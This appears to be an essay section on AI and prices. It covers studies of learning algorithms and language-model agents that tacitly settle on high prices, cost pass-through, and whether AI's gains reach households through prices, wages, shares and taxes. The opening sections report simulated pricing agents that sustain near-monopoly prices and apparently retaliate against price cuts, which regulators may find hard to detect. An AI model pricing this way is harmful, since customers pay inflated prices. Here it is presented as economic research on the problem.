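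### Algorithms that settle on high prices

Sellers can hand pricing to software too. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would compete. Two simulated firms sold similar products, and each chose one of 15 prices every period. Their programs used Q-learning, which keeps a score for every price the firm could charge after every combination of the two firms' last prices, or 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores per program. After each period, the program updates the score of the price it just charged, using the profit it earned and its estimate of later profits. It tries prices at random at first and later almost always picks the one with the highest score.

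The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. They still earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would make over ordinary competition. The replication *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) confirms this result. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both prices gradually returned to their old level. The researchers interpreted this as punishment, which is how a cartel makes cheating unprofitable.

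Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that interpretation. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs and also got high prices, about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. But a program usually cut its price even after its rival had raised its own, which makes no sense if price cuts are punishment for undercutting. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, yet the best plan for undercutting the rival would have raised profits by 17.5 percent on average. The programs had stopped experimenting before they found such plans.

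Customers pay the high price under either interpretation, but the remedy may depend on which is right. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had not trained together, prices fell to 13 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Replacing one firm's software could therefore lower prices for a while. Calvano and colleagues had found that programs with new partners partly restore high prices if they keep learning.

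Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, doubt that these programs pose much of a threat in real markets. The firms would have to start the same program at the same time with the same settings, which suggests an explicit agreement. The programs also learn slowly. In a typical version of the original experiment, prices took 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years for a firm that changes its price every hour, although prices began to rise much earlier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, reports little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

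The sharing of pricing software or data among competitors is a more familiar problem. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp warns that AI can make the information they exchange more complete and accurate. In July 2026 the US Justice Department reached a settlement with the property manager Willow Bridge that goes beyond price fixing to restrict exchanges of information between landlords.

### Language models as price setters

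Language models can adapt in far fewer than 850,000 periods. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers of identical goods in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most older learning algorithms eventually price close to cost in this market. In one run, a language model competed against a simple program that raised its price after each sale and lowered it after each period without one. The model matched the program's price from the third period on, and both reached the highest allowed price in period 21.

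The outcome depended heavily on what information the models had. Models that set a price every period, using a full record of past prices including their rival's, could keep prices high when they played each other. Prices fell to nearly the lowest level when the models received only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 periods. When Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with differing products, hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history lowered prices most.

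Comparing prices may not always help customers, because the technology that collects quotes for them can collect quotes for sellers too. A broker bidding privately for a load can't see other brokers' bids, but an insurer on a public comparison website can see its rivals' prices. If both firms in the two-firm example learn to charge $112, customers save nothing by comparing their prices.

Sellers have a reason to adopt language models even if prices don't stay high. When competing against four older learning algorithms, the models that saw only summaries earned 71 to 72 percent of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting. Customers would gain from the lower prices while rivals still used slower software. If prices later rose, the cause might be hard to identify. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) argues that a regulator may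 struggle to tell sellers who manipulate a market from sellers who price naively.

### What happened when costs fell

These experiments mostly show how high prices settle, not how much of a cost saving reaches customers. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (Tadigotla, October 2026) simulated two competing Q-learning sellers, then cut each seller's unit cost from 1.00 to 0.70. When both sellers could change their prices every period and see each other's latest price, one lowered its price by 55.6 percent of the cost cut and the other by 44.0 percent, on average over 60 simulated markets. For a $6 saving, that would mean price cuts of $3.34 and $2.64. The two sellers were identical, so the gap between them is probably due to chance.

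Under the simulation's demand formula, if the sellers could charge any price and each chose its best price given the other's, they would pass on about 94 percent of the cost cut. A monopolist that owned both would pass on about 24 percent. The learning programs fell in between, so in this market the sellers using them kept a good part of a saving that ordinary competition would have given to customers.

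The simulation has only two firms and one size of cost cut, and uses no real market data. Prices could move only in steps of 0.15, half the size of the cost cut, so the percentages for any single market are crude. Tadigotla also tested whether slow repricing matters more when sellers see outdated prices, and found no clear effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

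## The claim that AI will broadly benefit the public, premise by premise

Executives at AI companies often say that AI will make most things cheaper and that nearly everyone will benefit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the 2025 essay *Three Observations* that the price of many goods "will eventually fall dramatically." At an OpenAI town hall, he called AI "massively deflationary" and said the abundance it brings should be "an equalizing force in society," according to Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation*. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, argues in *AI Is an Economic Engine Propelling Productivity and Wages Up* (2025) that new technology raises productivity, unit costs fall, and "prices follow in competitive markets." It also argues that some jobs shrink while others grow, and that pay rises overall because the economy produces more.

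These claims are more conditional than the headlines suggest. Altman's essay also says that luxury goods and land may become much more expensive, and that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up," as Fox Business' *AI will help lower prices, but could be used by authoritarian governments* reports. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, concede that universal access to AI "will not happen automatically."

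"Broadly benefit" can mean three things. Suppose AI creates a gain of $10,000 for a town of 100 people. If 99 people get $1 each and one gets $9,901, everyone gains something. If 80 people gain $150 each and 20 lose $100 each, most people gain. If everyone gets between $80 and $120, the gains are widely shared. OpenAI's stated mission, that advanced AI "benefits all of humanity," requires only that everyone gain something. Altman and Pachocki also want the gains to be "widely shared," which is much harder to achieve.

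For intermediaries, the argument rests on five premises:

1. AI lowers intermediaries' costs substantially.
2. The savings reach the prices that intermediaries charge.
3. The customers are households, or firms that pass the savings on again.
4. What companies keep returns to the public through shares, pensions, wages and taxes.
5. Better service and wider access benefit people even where prices don't fall.

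Lower prices help households only if premises 2 and 3 are both true. The less prices fall, the more the claim depends on premises 4 and 5.

### Do costs fall substantially?

AI saves time on individual tasks. The International Center for Law & Economics describes a randomized trial in which law students with AI completed assignments 50 to 130 percent faster, and a study in which customer support staff with AI resolved 15 percent more issues per hour.

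Company results are much weaker. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80 percent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent of organizations reported any positive effect on operating profit, about the same as a year earlier (ITPro). According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their workforce, but only 14 percent reported a reduction a year later.

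However, profit is a poor measure of cost savings. If the public-benefit claim is right, an intermediary that saves $6 will cut its price by $6 and report no extra profit. So the flat 37 percent could mean that AI saves companies little, or that competition has already forced them to pass the savings on to customers. The small number of job cuts makes the first explanation more likely for now. Savings may also come later, after a period of training and reorganization, which sometimes took more than a decade with earlier technologies, according to Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group.

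National productivity figures are encouraging, but AI may not explain much of the improvement. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Syverson finds similar growth since mid-2022, at 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. If the faster growth lasted a decade, it would raise income per person by an extra 7 percent. But the faster growth began when spending on AI was still small. Industries that use more AI have seen somewhat larger improvements, though Syverson can't rule out chance.

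Forecasts of AI's economic effect range from the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that productivity will rise by less than 0.66 percent over ten years to Goldman Sachs economists' estimate that world output will rise by 7 percent. Acemoglu assumes that AI struggles with tasks that require judgment, which is harder to defend now than when he made the estimate.

### Do the savings reach prices?

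Much of CCIA's argument depends on the phrase "in competitive markets." There is so far little clear evidence that AI has cut prices in insurance, legal services or freight brokerage, and even under strong competition, firms pass on less of a saving when only some of them have it. McKinsey (2026) found that the share of large companies using AI agents widely in at least one part of the business rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at about 22 percent. If large intermediaries are adopting AI faster than their smaller rivals, they can keep more of what they save.

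The best reply is that such a lead is temporary because smaller firms can rent similar tools, and helping them adopt AI, as CCIA advises, would end it sooner. The premise is therefore more plausible for 2030 than for 2026, although nobody knows how long the delay will last in markets where customers rarely compare prices.

The overall price level is a bad test of Altman's claim, though critics sometimes cite high inflation as evidence against it. If wages rise by 4 percent and a lawyer's fee rises by 1 percent, the fee takes about 3 percent less work to pay. AI might even raise inflation at first. In a model that the International Center for Law & Economics describes, households that expect AI to make them richer start spending more before companies can produce more.

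### Do business customers pass the savings on?

Companies, not households, buy nearly all freight brokerage and much of the legal work and insurance that intermediaries sell. A household gains from cheaper freight only after several companies cut their prices. Suppose a freight broker saves $6, and the broker, a food manufacturer and a supermarket each pass on 80 percent of the savings they receive. Shoppers then save $3.07, or 75 cents if each company passes on half.

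When all competitors get the same saving, these losses before it reaches consumers may be small. Sangani provides evidence that food retailers passed on changes in commodity costs dollar for dollar. This suggests that a general fall in freight costs would also reach shoppers, because each additional crate of food has to be shipped. By contrast, when a bank pays less for legal advice on a merger, its cost of running an additional current account doesn't fall, so its customers may not benefit for years.

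Some savings reach households indirectly. An employer that pays less for its staff's health insurance might raise wages or reduce what employees contribute. A government that pays less for legal work can cut taxes or improve services. Either can also keep the money for something else.

As Altman's remark about land suggests, households may not keep even the price cuts they receive. If every renter in a crowded city saves $500 a year on other things and spends half of that competing for the same apartments, rents rise and landlords get $250 of each renter's savings. More housing would prevent this, but AI can't make land in a popular city less scarce.

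### Does what companies keep return to the public?

Defenders of the claim can point out that the public owns the companies. Shares made up a record 33 percent of American household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

Most of the public owns little stock. The poorer half of households, ranked by wealth, held 1.1 percent of shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1 percent held $28.3 trillion in these assets, including $13.3 trillion held by the richest 0.1 percent. The next 9 percent held $20.9 trillion.

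Pensions spread the gains more widely, but not evenly. Federal Reserve data show that the 0.9 percent of households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of wealth hold 10.6 percent of the money in retirement accounts whose value depends on investments, and 5 percent of the claims to pensions that promise a set income. Retirees with a promised income get the same check however well shares perform, so higher profits first benefit the employer or government that funds the pension.

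Ownership could determine whether households as a whole benefit from automation. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares two versions of a simulated economy. In one, automation hits low-skilled workers hard, makes old equipment obsolete and benefits a small group of owners, and households consume less than they would without it. In the other, productivity gains are larger, ownership is broader, and households consume more. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between the two. The result is more a warning about ownership than a forecast, because the pessimistic version is a deliberate stress test.

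Wages are a more promising route, because far more people depend on them. But workers' share of American output fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). By another measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which they make up less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

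Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. If their share drops from 63.9 to 52.8 percent, average pay still rises as long as output per hour grows by more than 21 percent, which it has since 2000. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, adds that much of the money has not gone to company owners. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose 68 percent while rental income rose 92 percent, and rental income includes the rent that homeowners would otherwise pay for their own homes. This is a fair correction, but corporate profits are also growing quickly. They rose 9 percent in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

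Labor's share of income began declining decades ago, so AI can't be the main cause. GDN Online names weaker unions and globalization among the causes. Economists quoted by S&P Global (2026) think AI has contributed since the pandemic and could push the share lower.

CCIA replies that productivity does raise pay. It calculates that average hourly pay and benefits, after inflation, rose about 62 percent between 1973 and 2025, or roughly 0.9 percent a year. Quartz cites an Economic Policy Institute estimate that productivity has grown eight times as fast as a typical worker's pay since 1979. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because only the average reflects the pay of the very highest earners. Recent data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) don't support CCIA's case, since hourly pay and benefits fell by 0.1 percent after inflation in the year to the second quarter of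 2026.

The effect on wages also depends heavily on the job. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models three groups of workers. Pay falls for those whom AI can replace, such as legal clerks and customer service staff. It rises in line with the economy for workers such as doctors and teachers, and faster than the economy for the engineers who build AI. "Everyone gains" is therefore false in this model unless the government steps in, though the total gain is large enough to compensate those who lose.

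Taxes already return part of any extra profit to the public, but AI companies seem to think that today's taxes and share ownership won't spread the gains far enough. OpenAI has suggested that governments consider higher taxes on corporate income, large capital gains and "sustained AI-driven returns" (Fortune (2026)). The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes a further proposal to pay citizens dividends from AI-driven growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects "taxes on people like me," according to Jackson and Kanik. Such proposals cost a company little until a government acts on them.

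### Do quality and access make up for unchanged prices?

AI's benefits may not appear in prices. The law students in the trial also wrote clearer and better organized documents. The economists Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, argue that national accounts tend to miss such improvements, along with time savings.

But a company that wants to keep its savings has good reason to claim that its service has improved, and the claim is easy to make. One test would be to offer customers a choice between the old service at $94 and the improved one at $100. Sellers rarely offer that choice, so we usually don't know whether the improvement is worth $6 to customers.

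The gains from wider access are easier to count. Altman and Pachocki give the examples of someone trying to deal with a medical bill or understand a legal decision. Suppose ten of 100 households each pay a lawyer $600 to review a contract. A 10 percent price cut would save them $600 in total. If a free AI system gives 30 of the other households help worth $50 each, they gain $1,500 in total. Those 30 households are also likely to be poorer, which makes wider access the best argument that most people will gain.

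A $1,500 loss by a single household that followed bad advice would cancel the whole gain. And when people gain by using AI instead of an intermediary, this shows that AI is useful to the public but doesn't show that intermediaries share their own savings.

### One household's part of the $6

Suppose a country has 100 households, and each makes 100 purchases a year on which AI saves an intermediary $6, for a total of $600 per household. These include indirect purchases, such as the freight in the price of food. Households receive 80 percent of the saving through lower prices if pass-through is high, and 20 percent if it is low. Companies keep the rest as profit. The government takes a fifth of that profit and divides it equally among all households, and shareholders get the remainder. For simplicity, assume that all the shareholders live in the country and that sales don't change.

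| Household's shares | Gain with high pass-through | Gain with low pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| None | $504 | $216 |
| Average for the poorer half | $506 | $224 |
| Average for the whole country | $600 | $600 |
| Ten times the country's average | $1,464 | $4,056 |

The second row uses the real American figure of 1.1 percent for the poorer half. In general,

*household's gain = saving × [ρ + (1 − ρ)(t + (1 − t)h)]*

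where ρ is here the share of the saving that reaches households' prices, t is the share of profit that the government taxes and returns, and h is the household's shareholding as a multiple of the average. When h is 1, the household gets $600 whatever happens to prices. When h is below 1, a price cut is better. Because a small number of rich households pull up the average, most households are well below it.

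Every household gains something in both columns, but only the high pass-through gains come close to being "widely shared." With high pass-through, the household with ten times the average shareholding gains about three times as much as the household with no shares, compared with about 19 times as much when pass-through is low.

The table leaves out the people whose work AI replaces. The total saving of $60,000 is roughly what an employer might spend on one office worker. If AI replaces that worker and they soon find an equally productive job, the country is $60,000 better off. If they spend the year unemployed, the other households' gains are no larger than the worker's loss, so the country as a whole is no better off. With high pass-through, most households would then be about $500 ahead, while the worker's household would be about $59,500 behind.

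How often this happens depends on the speed of change. Syverson finds remarkably little effect on employment in AI's first years, and notes that the economy easily absorbed earlier technologies that added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. He is less confident that it could absorb productivity growth of 5 to 10 percent a year, which some AI enthusiasts predict. In McKinsey's survey, 39 percent of respondents expect AI to reduce their workforce over the next year, though the previous year's respondents overestimated such cuts.

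### Countries that import AI

If all the companies that keep the savings are foreign and pay no tax in the country, its households gain only from lower prices. In the example, each household gets $480 and $12,000 of the $60,000 goes abroad when pass-through is high, while each gets $120 and $48,000 goes abroad when it is low. Premise 4 fails almost completely, so competition matters even more in such a country than in the United States.

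Usually only part of the money leaves the country. A Portuguese insurer with Portuguese owners keeps its profits in Portugal, and only its AI fees go to California. Those fees can still matter, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model of a foreign AI monopolist. But a country can benefit from AI without building it, as it can from other imports. If providers compete, or local firms can run open models, the fees stay low. Households and pension funds can also buy shares in foreign AI companies, although those in poorer countries have less money to invest.

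The White House's Council of Economic Advisers predicted in 2026 that AI could make leading countries grow faster than the rest, with the United States well placed. The International Center for Law & Economics considers the evidence for this still limited. Even the United States imports much of its AI equipment. Fortune (2026) reports that US net imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion in 2023. In GDP, an imported server is added as investment and subtracted as an import, so buying it adds nothing to American output, although using it may.

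### Which policies help with which premise

| Policy | Premise it acts on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Savings reach prices | Cases are slow, and a dominant firm may also be the cheapest |
| Easier switching | Savings reach prices | Does little where a new firm has to learn the customer's affairs from scratch |
| Fee disclosure | Savings reach prices | Customers may ignore the fees while rivals use them to coordinate |
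| Public procurement | Customers pass savings on | Covers only what governments buy, and low bids may mean poor quality |
| Taxing profits | Kept savings return to the public | May discourage investment, and can miss profits earned abroad |

CCIA accepts a role for competition law, provided that authorities judge companies by their effect on consumers. That standard suits pricing problems reasonably well, but it is less suited to a merger that lowers prices by weakening small suppliers' bargaining position, because the suppliers' losses may not count.

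Easier switching works without proof that a firm broke the law. For example, governments can require companies to hand over customers' records in a standard form so that an AI agent can collect rival quotes. Fee disclosure is even cheaper, but the American rules on real estate commissions suggest that it achieves little if customers don't act on what they learn. Telling shippers privately about the gap on their own loads would be more useful than publishing every broker's prices.

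Public procurement is the most direct of the five routes. When a city puts its legal work or insurance out to competitive bids every two years, firms have to pass on part of their AI savings to win, and the city has no shareholders to claim those savings. Residents still depend on the city to spend the money well.

Profit taxes and price competition can benefit a household without shares by the same amount. If ρ and t are both 20 percent in the example, such a household gains $216. Raising either one to 40 percent increases its gain to $312. But the tax has this effect only if the government returns the money equally. Lower prices from competition also leave less profit to tax.

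Profit taxes may also bring in too little when people need help most. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopoly AI company's profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it replaces. Until those profits are large enough to cover the losses, the government also has to tax the engineers and other workers whose pay AI is raising.

In the same model with competing AI companies, the right tax depends on which version of the claim a government wants to make true. To make sure nobody ends up worse off, the government has to raise the tax rate on those highly paid workers at first but can lower it later, as economic growth makes compensation more affordable. For all workers to gain equally, it has to keep raising the rate as AI improves.
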